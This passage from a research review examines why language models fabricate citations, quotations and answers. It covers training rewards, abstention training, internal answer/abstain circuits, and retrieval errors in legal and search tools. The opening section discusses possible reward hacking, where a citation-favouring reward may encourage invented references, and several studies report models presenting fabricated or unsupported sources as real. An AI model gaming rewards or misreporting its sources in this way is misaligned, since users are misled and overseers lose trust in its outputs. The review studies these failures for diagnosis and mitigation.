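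The judge preferred the assistant's answer in 86% of pairs, mainly because it contained more citations. In the 904 pairs where both answers had the same number of citations, that rate fell to 51.6%, counting each tie as half a win. The judge called 856 of those pairs ties and chose the assistant's answer in 38 of the other 48, so plausible details may have had a small effect.

A reward for citing sources could therefore favour models that fabricate more, even if nobody intended it. But the judge was one Naboulsi built, so the result does not show that any developer's reward system behaves this way.

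#### Following instructions without the facts

Instruction-following could produce the same results, because post-training teaches a model to do what the user asks. If the user asks for two citations and the model cannot recall or look up suitable ones, it can satisfy the request only by inventing them. That would explain why post-trained models respond so strongly to requests for citations, and why fabrication rises early in post-training, when models first learn to follow instructions. The comparison with longer answers does not rule this out, because it controls for length but not for instruction-following.

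Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. To settle the question, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards, for example rewarding one for any citation and another only for citations that exist. Neither explanation requires an intention to deceive, and the experiment did not test for one.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, usually by rewarding correct final answers in subjects such as mathematics. The evidence is mixed on whether this raises or lowers hallucination. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Yao and colleagues, who found that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucinations, while either stage alone tended to increase them. It also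 cites Li and Ng, who found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucinations even after supervised fine-tuning.

The evidence on abstention is more consistent. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied mathematics problems that lack the information needed to solve them. They found that standard reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which models declined to answer these problems by more than 80%. This drop is expected if every training problem has a solution, because declining then never earns a reward.

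The reasoning itself may also contribute. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) examines hallucinated tool use, such as calling a tool the model does not have. In one experiment, two copies of Qwen2.5-7B received the same training data and rewards, but only one had to write out its reasoning before acting. Hallucinated tool calls increased moderately in the copy that acted directly and much more in the one that reasoned first. The comparison used one small model, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

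Reasoning can still remove errors when the model has the information and only needs to work through it. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. A model cannot work out a birthday it doesn't know this way. Studies that mix the two kinds of question could easily reach opposite conclusions about reasoning.

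### Training models to abstain

Small changes to the training data can restore much of the lost caution. When Shi and colleagues made problems with no answer 10% of the reinforcement learning data, models again declined to answer many unanswerable problems, with little loss of accuracy on solvable ones.

To train a model to abstain, developers first need to decide which questions it cannot answer. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) describes an entry in a contest that deducted a point for each wrong answer. The team labelled a question unanswerable if its own system got it wrong. For supervised fine-tuning, the team paired those questions with "I don't know" and the others with the correct answer. For preference optimisation, it ranked "I don't know" above the system's wrong answer. The labels depend on the system, so a stronger model would need new ones.

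Such training can go too far. Li, Tang and Yang (2024), in *Know the Unknown*, trained Llama 2 7B to recognise when a supplied text did not contain the answer. In the test, the prompt told every version of the model to write "Not Provided" in such cases:

| Version of the model | Correct when the text was sufficient | Declined when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 58.3% |
| Trained to recognise insufficient text | 52.4% | 84.4% |
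| Then trained on ordinary questions | 77.0% | 20.9% |
| Then trained to follow all the instructions in a prompt | 79.7% | 93.0% |

After the first round of training, the model declined more often when it should, but it lost about a third of its correct answers. Further training on ordinary question answering restored those answers but removed most of the model's caution. Only the last version did well on both measures. To train it, Li and colleagues added requirements such as word limits to the questions and used GPT-4 to produce example answers checked against every instruction. Llama 2 is an old model, but the third row shows how easily later training can undo a model's willingness to abstain.

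Newer work reports smaller drawbacks. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that teaching a model to decline unanswerable questions is straightforward and doesn't harm its performance on other tasks. Longer answers were harder to improve, because models learned to avoid errors by including less information. A reward for factual accuracy therefore also has to account for how much the answer tells the user.

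Developers can also train models on questions about things that do not exist. The benchmark *HypoTermQA* (2024) builds questions from pairs of invented and real terms. In *HypoTermInstruct*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel built a training set of 11,151 questions about nonexistent terms, with answers that acknowledge the uncertainty. They replaced some of the ordinary examples in supervised fine-tuning with these questions and answers, and compared each model with a control that kept the ordinary examples. Across 400 training runs on two small models, median scores for handling invented terms rose by between 1.36% and 26.46%, depending on the setup. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by about 0.3%. General factual accuracy improved by only 0.5% to 0.6%, so the models mostly learned to recognise invented terms, a skill they would need to question an imaginary syndrome or software package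 in a user's prompt.

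## What happens inside a model when it answers without knowing?

Models often contain an internal signal that they lack an answer, but it can be too weak to stop them from giving one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, recognising a name can suppress the default tendency to decline, even when the model doesn't know the fact in question. In ten open models, the parts that favour answering mostly act before those that favour abstaining, and the later correction is often too weak to prevent an answer. Nobody seems to have measured whether the words "don't hallucinate" change any of these signals.

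A model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers, called activations, and the final list determines the probabilities for the next token. Some patterns in the activations, called *features*, correspond to recognisable things, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. Researchers can watch when a feature is active. To test whether it influences the answer, they can strengthen or suppress it while the model runs and see whether the answer changes.

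### A familiar name can switch off caution

Anthropic's March 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the labels that mark a chat, Haiku continued with "Pickleball". When asked about the same unfamiliar name in a chat, it replied with an apology that it could find no definitive record of him.

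The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so Haiku declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency. Asking which sport Michael Batkin plays also activates features that promote naming a sport, but they are too weak to override the default.

For Michael Jordan, features related to the basketball player activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones. Haiku then answers "Basketball".

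The researchers tested this account by changing the features. Strengthening the "known answer" features made Haiku assign Batkin a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them when the question was about Jordan sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport. But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. Most effects also required changes much larger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit explains only part of the behaviour.

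The circuit can misfire when Haiku recognises a person but doesn't know the fact the user wants. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

Some "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing these features far enough made Haiku decline to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the model recognises a name, this wrongly suppresses the default refusal, and the model produces a plausible answer. A model could therefore be more likely to make a false attribution when asked about a famous author than about an unknown one, but a single example can't establish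 that.

Anthropic's evidence comes from only a few prompts. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models using many more names. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

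Ferrando and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many possible features, of which only a few are active at once. Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the features for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men".

Strengthening that feature made the smaller Gemma 2 model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Preventing the model from producing the feature greatly reduced its refusals. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

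The features came from the base model, but they also controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have linked an existing signal of unfamiliarity to refusal, instead of creating a new signal.

A model can also recognise a name but have the wrong facts stored about it. A forum post on later experiments, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, reports that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when tested in Arabic. Strengthening or suppressing the recognition features still worked in such cases.

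### When the correction is too weak

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the decision to answer just before the model writes its first token. At that point the model has a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers separated the tokens that typically begin an admission of not knowing from all the others, and calculated:

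margin = highest logit of an answering token − highest logit of an abstaining token

A positive margin means the model favours answering. The ratio of the leading answering token's probability to the leading abstaining token's is *e* raised to the power of the margin. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so the answering token was about 26 times as probable.

Since every layer adds to the same list of numbers, the margin can be broken down into contributions from the layers' components. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. Apart from a small starting term:

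margin = contribution of component 1 + contribution of component 2 + …

Suppose the early components contribute +6 in total to the margin and the late ones −4. The margin is then +2, so the model answers even though the late components pushed it towards abstaining.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that matter by giving each one an adjustable dial, from fully off to fully on. They first set the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the dials towards "on" and, separately, towards "off". The components whose dials resisted this pressure form what they call the commit-abstain circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of each model's components.

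The test covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from five families, and three benchmarks:

- KUQ has general questions with no definitive answer.
- SQuAD 2.0 has questions about a passage that may not contain the answer.
- MuSiQue has questions that require several documents, some of which may be missing.

The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Margins were generally lower for unanswerable questions, so information about answerability reached the output. But 27% of unanswerable questions still had a positive margin, and this share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

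The two kinds of question looked similar through most of the network. Contributions in favour of answering built up until about 80% of the way through, even when the model eventually abstained correctly. In those cases, they then turned sharply negative. When the model wrongly answered, they kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell too little to make it abstain.

Nguyen and colleagues then amplified each group of components. They also trained a small separate network to read the circuit's contributions and decide whether the model should answer:

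| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Original margin | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Components favouring answers amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Components favouring abstention amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Separate network reading the circuit | about 25% | 12.7% |

The first row differs slightly from the 27% above because it comes from a test set. The 25% is inferred from the network's accuracy rather than published, and it assumes that half the questions were unanswerable, as the other figures imply.

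Amplifying either group reduced one kind of error and increased the other, much like changing a confidence threshold. The separate network reduced both kinds, and its decisions were correct 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the original margin. Most of that gain came from answering questions the model would have declined unnecessarily. The network prevented only about one in six of the unsupported answers.

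A similar network that read randomly chosen components outside the circuit was right only 69.4% of the time, so the circuit contains useful information. An existing detector that reads a model's full activations averaged 79.2%, so identifying the circuit adds only about two percentage points of accuracy.

Removing the components that favour answering turned far more abstentions into answers (31.7%) than answers into abstentions (3.4%). If these components only pushed the models towards answering, removing them should have made the models abstain more. They also help separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

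The results also apply only to questions that the model should decline. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as an invented reference when a suitable real paper exists. Strengthening abstention could have side effects. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) finds separate patterns for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and unsafe requests, but changing one pattern also affects how often the model abstains for the other reasons.

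### Can activations reveal a fabricated citation?

Naboulsi trained probes on the activations of Tülu 3 8B to tell fabricated citations from real ones. He used 4,587 citations that the model had written, about half of them fabricated, and averaged the activations over each citation's tokens.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.886 on citations from questions it had not seen in training. This means that if one fabricated citation and one real citation are picked at random, the probe has an 88.6% chance of giving the fabricated one the higher score. It doesn't mean that the probe classifies 88.6% of citations correctly. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

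Naboulsi had first tried a general truth probe, trained on 4,026 true and false statements about science and common misconceptions. It scored 0.947 on similar statements but only 0.434 on citations. When he retrained it with randomly shuffled labels, the scores ranged from 0.398 to 0.625, so 0.434 is no different from guessing. The signal that separates true from false statements in this model does not seem to separate real from invented citations, at least in a form this probe can detect.

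The 0.886 score shows that the model's activations differ between real and fake citations, but not that the model "knows" which are fake. Naboulsi supplied the labels, and the classifier could use any pattern in the activations that matched them. For example, invented titles might use more generic wording than real ones, and the activations would reflect that wording. He did rule out one alternative, question difficulty, which scored only 0.522.

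Naboulsi also didn't test whether changing the activations would change the citations the model writes, so the pattern may have no effect on them. The result comes from a compressed copy of one small model, because he could not afford to run the planned test on a 70-billion-parameter version. Since the probe reads the citation's own tokens, it could help flag a fabrication but could not stop the model from starting one.

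### How one wrong token leads to others

After making an error, models tend to write text that fits it, in explanations as well as in references. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied questions where ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false explanation. When asked about those false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 87%. Missing knowledge therefore doesn't explain many of the false claims, which the models probably made to support the answer they had already given.

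*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes fabricated answers to associations the model learned in training. In one of its examples, a mention of "Lion King" makes the model more likely to write "Elton John". A wrong phrase likewise makes phrases associated with it more likely, and repeating the error strengthens the effect.

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) ran 61 prompts 20 times each on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, to find when right and wrong answers separate. On 27 prompts, the model gave both right and wrong answers. Because the prompt was identical each time, only the random choice of tokens could explain the difference. In nearly all the cases he analysed, the model's predictions diverged as soon as it had chosen the first token.

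Akarlar then copied activations between runs that gave right and wrong answers. Activations from a wrong run turned up to 87.5% of right answers wrong, while activations from a right run corrected at most 33.3% of wrong answers. He concludes that a model falls into error easily but has difficulty recovering.

That conclusion is less certain than it seems from the percentages. Each figure comes from 24 trials on eight prompts, and simply rerunning those prompts gave a right answer only 10.4% of the time. Wrong answers may therefore have been common without any intervention, but Akarlar doesn't report how often they occurred. He also argues that correcting an error requires changes at several steps, but the paper gives three different success rates, from 12.5% to 33.3%, for what appears to be the same single-step change.

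A model can start an answer correctly and still get it wrong. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines wrong answers from models that seem to have the right one available. In about 80% of these failures, the model began with a form of the right answer and diverged later, while in the rest the first token was already wrong. Checking only the first token would therefore miss most of these errors.

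A model may be better able to change course between sentences than in the middle of one. In a separate experiment on a harmful request, Anthropic's researchers found that Haiku began to comply and refused only at the start of the next sentence. Features that promote grammar and consistency had pushed it to finish the first sentence. The same could happen with an invented reference, which would explain why a warning sometimes follows the fabrication instead of replacing it, but the researchers did not test this.

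### Could "don't hallucinate" work?

In *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, posting as yoavg (2024), argues that the instruction could work, though it may seem pointless because a model that could tell when it was hallucinating would presumably not need it. For the instruction to work, the model must have some internal signal related to hallucination that can influence its behaviour, and training must have connected the words of the instruction to that signal.

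Goldberg thinks training could easily make this connection if the signal exists, for example by rewarding the better of two answers to prompts that contain the instruction. He suspects developers of commercial models have already done so.

His first condition holds for at least some questions. Changing the familiar-name features or amplifying parts of the commit-abstain circuit changes whether a model answers. The evidence is weaker for invented citations, because Naboulsi's probe shows only that an observer can detect a relevant pattern.

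There is also evidence that instructions can get models to use such signals. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, gave three older models questions about passages that did not always contain the answers. Even with an ordinary prompt, a simple classifier could often detect from a model's activations whether a question was answerable, including when the model answered an unanswerable one.

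Slobodkin and colleagues then added a hint about what to reply if the question had no answer. One model's score for detecting unanswerable questions rose from 5.7 to 85.6 out of 100 on one benchmark. Scores on answerable questions fell by about 8% on average. The hint gave the models a specific alternative to answering, so "don't hallucinate" alone might help less.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test of Goldberg's argument. The researchers first gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain and estimated confidence from the probabilities of the answers. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

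Confidence in the first round predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. With the new prompt, GPT-4o's wrong answers fell from 363 to 134, and its right answers fell from 637 to 300. The prompt removed 63% of the wrong answers but also 53% of the right ones, which is only slightly better than dropping answers at random.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers directly changed Gemma 3 27B's internal confidence signal. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered the signal to the lowest level they tested, and on 7.0% when they raised it. The accuracy of the answers it gave fell much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. The signal therefore strongly affected whether Gemma answered but was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. An instruction that relied on it would prevent few errors for each right answer lost.

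Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to answer only above a stated confidence. Raising this threshold made them abstain more, but with the first wording of the instruction, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. A model can therefore have a usable signal and still fail to act on it when the instruction is worded a certain way, which is why Goldberg's second condition matters.

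#### What the instruction changes

An instruction could work by changing the model's confidence or by changing how much confidence the model needs before answering. Kumaran and colleagues favour the second explanation, because confidence measured before the instruction still predicted abstention afterwards. But a measurement taken before the instruction can't show whether the instruction also changed the activations. When they measured confidence with the instruction in place, it already reflected the stated threshold.

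Some abstention may have little to do with uncertainty. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) finds that offering "Unknown" as an option can make models choose it. When "Triangular" or "Cerulean" replaced "Unknown", models chose the meaningless word at a similar rate, within 6.2 percentage points. When the extra option was removed, they answered between 52.5% and 83.4% of the affected questions correctly. A rise in abstention is therefore not enough to show that an instruction made a model use an internal signal about what it knows.

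Researchers could test this by measuring Nguyen and colleagues' margin with "don't hallucinate" in the prompt, with an unrelated sentence of the same length, and with neither. If the instruction lowered the margin equally for answerable and unanswerable questions, it would only be making the model more cautious in general. If it lowered the margin mainly for unanswerable ones, the model would be using information about what it can answer, as Goldberg proposes.

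## How much fabrication remains when the model is given documents?

Giving a model documents can remove about half of its unsupported claims, but many remain. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 difficult questions and found that about 60% of its claims were hallucinated without web search and about 30% with it. Search also changes the type of error. Models then usually link to real pages on the right topic, but those pages often don't support the sentences that cite them.

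### One question, four steps

A system with retrieval searches for documents, selects some of the results, reads them as part of its context and writes an answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, give an example in which most of these steps went wrong. They asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. The tool's workings are not public, but its answer suggests what happened:

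1. Search: no document could answer the question, so the search returned the nearest text. Magesh and colleagues think it matched the word "judge" and the name of a plaintiff, William Luther.
2. Selection: the tool kept *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure case.
3. Reading: Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion, which concerned an earlier decision by Judge Ellis. The model confused their roles.
4. Writing: the model presented the case as one of Wilgarten's notable opinions and gave a genuine citation for it.

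The model cited a real source for a claim that the source did not support. The search made this error likely, but the model could still have detected that Wilgarten's name was missing from the opinion.

Altered quotations and nonexistent sources usually enter during writing, because the model generates the words or the link itself. The EBU and BBC describe a Perplexity answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. A union leader had said that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted the leader as saying that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". In an example from *ReportBench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro described a system for counting bus passengers and linked to a page that did not exist.

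Rewording a question can also affect the answer because, according to *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), paraphrases of the same question can retrieve different documents.

### Why poor documents still produce confident answers

When a search fails, the model can still write an answer from its parametric knowledge, and documents on a related topic supply names and dates that make a guess look well informed. If a document contains most of the answer, the model may fabricate the rest. A model can also report a document accurately and still be wrong because the document is outdated. In the EBU and BBC study, Microsoft's Copilot cited a 2006 BBC article for the claim that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

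Assistants with search also rarely decline to answer. The EBU and BBC counted 17 refusals among 3,113 questions. They cite NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that chatbots' non-response rate on news topics fell from 31% to 0% in the year to August 2025, as the chatbots adopted web search.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured how often models fabricate answers to questions that the supplied documents can't answer. He generated the documents from a database, so he knew exactly what they left out. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, and others were about a detail that a particular document omitted. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best of 35 open models fabricated answers to 1.19% of these questions, and other leading models fabricated answers to 5–7%.

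A model's skill at finding facts did not reliably keep it from inventing them. In one set of runs, GLM 4.5 Air and Qwen3 235B-A22B had similar overall accuracy (92.2% and 89.3%), but GLM fabricated answers to 5.7% of the questions about information missing from the documents, and Qwen to 22.8%. A test with questions only about facts in the documents would miss most of this difference.

### Legal research tools in 2024

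Magesh and colleagues ran the first preregistered test of commercial legal research tools that use retrieval. They asked three products 202 questions and checked the answers by hand. Some vendors had advertised that such tools avoid hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

A response counted as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or cited a source that did not support its claim, even if the source was real. A response counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or answered correctly without a citation.

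| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

The last column is calculated from the rounded figures. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same rate across all questions, but Practical Law's rate more than doubles when incomplete responses are left out. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for at least one error.

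All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. Many of the remaining errors were misreadings of real cases. In one case, the court described a defendant's announcement, and Westlaw presented it as the court's own position. LexisNexis's promise could therefore be true of its links even if users still received false statements about the law.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test, and the models used in such products have changed several times since.

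### Search assistants and research agents since 2025

#### Nonexistent links

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the links that ten models produced on 100 research tasks. They counted a link as hallucinated if it did not load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy. The abstract gives a total of 53,090 links, but the counts for the ten models add up to 23,269.

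Depending on the model, between 3.0% and 13.3% of links were hallucinated. The combined rate was 10.7% for two deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, and 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. But Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied most of the agents' links and had a rate of 13.3%, while OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%.

Rao and colleagues consider their rates lower bounds, partly because they excluded pages that blocked automated visits. But a real page that the archive never saved would count as hallucinated, so some rates could also be too high. Most of these models date from 2024 and early 2025.

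#### Real links that do not support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with web search on 130 research questions. For each claim and its cited page, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the share of claims that the cited page supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

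Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% of the pages it linked to were relevant, but only 47.7% of its claims had support. A reader who opened the links and skimmed the pages could easily think the report was reliable.

These rates depend partly on how the researchers matched claims to citations. When a citation came at the end of a passage, they applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may have applied to only some of them. They then calibrated a language model on 50 to 100 judgements and used it to check whether the cited page supported each claim.

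*HalluHard* is a more demanding test, with 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and coding whose questions are meant to require niche knowledge. The judge, also a language model, can read full papers and other PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if its reference is wrong or the source does not support its content. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content judgements.

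One claim cited the real SimpleQA paper but said the benchmark's questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", when its designers required answers that would not change over time. Checking only that the reference was real would not have caught this error.

GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search also had a rate of about 30%. Fan and colleagues judged whole answers for coding and separate claims for the other subjects, so the overall average mixes the two measures. They took 200 of their legal questions from Magesh and colleagues, but the rates are not comparable with the earlier 17% to 33%, which are shares of responses, not claims.

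#### Altered quotations

For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity available in May and June 2025. Of 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation's accuracy. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot. These problems include correct words attributed to the wrong person, so the share with altered or invented wording is probably lower.

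Problems with sources were more common. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 45% had at least one significant issue of any kind. DW reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems. In a narrower comparison of the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues of any kind fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, which suggests some progress.

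#### Where research agents go wrong

An unsupported citation doesn't always mean that the model invented the claim. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source research systems in which some models search or take notes and another, the orchestrator, assembles the report. On 20 requests, cited sources supported 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit.

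About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were claims that weren't adequately supported by the material the responsible model had received. Most of the others were citation errors, such as the orchestrator taking a claim from its material but leaving out the citation. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open model, 95% of errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it. AI-Q therefore needs better citation handling more than TrajectoryKit does.

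Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 3.8% of AI-Q's short extracts from single documents, but in 70.8% of the sampled sentences from its notes combining several documents.

### Instructions for using documents

For documents over about 20,000 tokens, Anthropic's guide suggests asking Claude to extract word-for-word quotations first and base its analysis on those. It also suggests telling Claude to use only the supplied documents, or to find a quotation for each claim and remove any claim that lacks one. The guide reports no tests of these methods.

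#### "Answer only from the text"

Hintsanen's small test comes closest to testing this advice under controlled conditions. An instruction to abstain without sufficient evidence removed all of GPT-4o's unsupported answers. The effect was much smaller in AI-Q, a research agent, when Hirsch and colleagues added one sentence to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

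On 50 requests, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.6% with the added instruction. The standard errors were 3.9 and 3.2 points, so the improvement is uncertain. Replacing the combined notes with extracts from the cited pages raised the share to 69.7%. Citation precision, the share of citations relevant to the claims they accompany, rose from 87.6% to 91.0% with the instruction and to 94.1% with the extracts. Neither change noticeably affected the reports' quality scores.

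#### "Quote the source word for word"

A model asked for a person's own words may not quote them exactly. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a system that extracts parents' concerns from interview transcripts. The prompt asked for concerns drawn from the parent's own words but did not require verbatim quotations. 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations matched the transcript, compared with 95.0% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. The test used only ten transcripts.

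In another experiment, *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 14 models answered 222 questions about medical guidelines and were explicitly told to copy quotations exactly. Of GPT-5.4's quotations, 97.4% matched the source. The different tasks may explain some of the gap between the two experiments, but stating the requirement takes little effort.

No controlled test appears to compare extracting quotations before writing with adding them during writing. Zhang and colleagues tested only the second method.

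#### "Cite each sentence"

Zhang and colleagues' prompt required a citation and a short exact quotation for every clinical claim. All the models received the same guideline sections. Software checked the wording of the quotations, and a language model judged whether they supported every part of each claim.

Most models attached an exact quotation to more than 90% of their claims, but far fewer claims had full support. The researchers then changed one instruction. Instead of "a SHORT verbatim passage", they asked for one that supported "EVERY point the claim makes". The results for seven of the models were:

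| Model | Quotations that matched the source | Claims fully supported, short quotation requested | Claims fully supported, every point requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 79.9% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 78.4% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 70.7% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 36.7% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 25.8% | 30.9% |
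| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.2% | 13.0% | 8.3% |

The third column averages three runs, while the others come from one run each. Text counted as matching even if it had small formatting differences or marked omissions.

Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 11.3 points from the new instruction, but that figure counts only claims with an exact quotation and uses their first run as the baseline. Across all claims, and against the average of the three runs, the gain is about seven points. GPT-4.1 mini did worse because it attached exact quotations to fewer claims.

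When a claim lacked full support, the quotation usually supported part of it but left out a detail. When a model searched the guideline sections again for the missing evidence, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% in the first run to 85.1%. Most of the claims without full support were not invented, and for many of them Claude had read the evidence but had not quoted enough of it.

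The experiment had no version without citations, so it can't show whether requiring them made the answers more accurate. It does show that the wording of the request affects how easily a reader can check the answers. The questions also favoured the models, since the guidelines contained the answers.

### Letting software copy the quotation

Software can prevent altered quotations by doing the copying itself. It splits each document into passages and gives each passage an identifier. The model writes a claim followed by an identifier, and the software copies the matching passage into the answer. The software rejects any identifier that isn't on its list.

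*Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami, 2025) describes a research assistant that accepts only identifiers of passages retrieved in the current session and must link each claim to at least one passage. Onweller and colleagues report that Anthropic's Citations API returns the exact position of the cited text in the source document. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* argues for letting software copy bibliographic records so that the model can't change an author or a DOI.

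One of Claude Opus 5's answers in Zhang and colleagues' test shows what a pointer can and can't guarantee. Claude wrote that a patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition. It quoted a guideline passage saying that patients "should be counseled about the benefits of low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin" for this purpose.

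Suppose a pointer system had labelled that passage P14. Claude would write the same sentence followed by "P14", and the software would insert the passage word for word. The quotation would be real and exact, but it wouldn't support the detail about 12 weeks, which the passage doesn't mention. That detail may still be correct, and it may appear elsewhere in the guideline.

The pointer could also be wrong. If Claude wrote "P41" and that passage was about salt, the software would still copy the advice on salt exactly. Looking up an identifier can't establish whether the passage supports the claim, because that requires a judgement about meaning.

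Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that pointers would most help models that misquote their sources. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the exact-match check on 31% of its quotations, and pointers could remove those errors. Claude Opus 5's quotations all matched the source, so pointers would fix none of its unsupported details.

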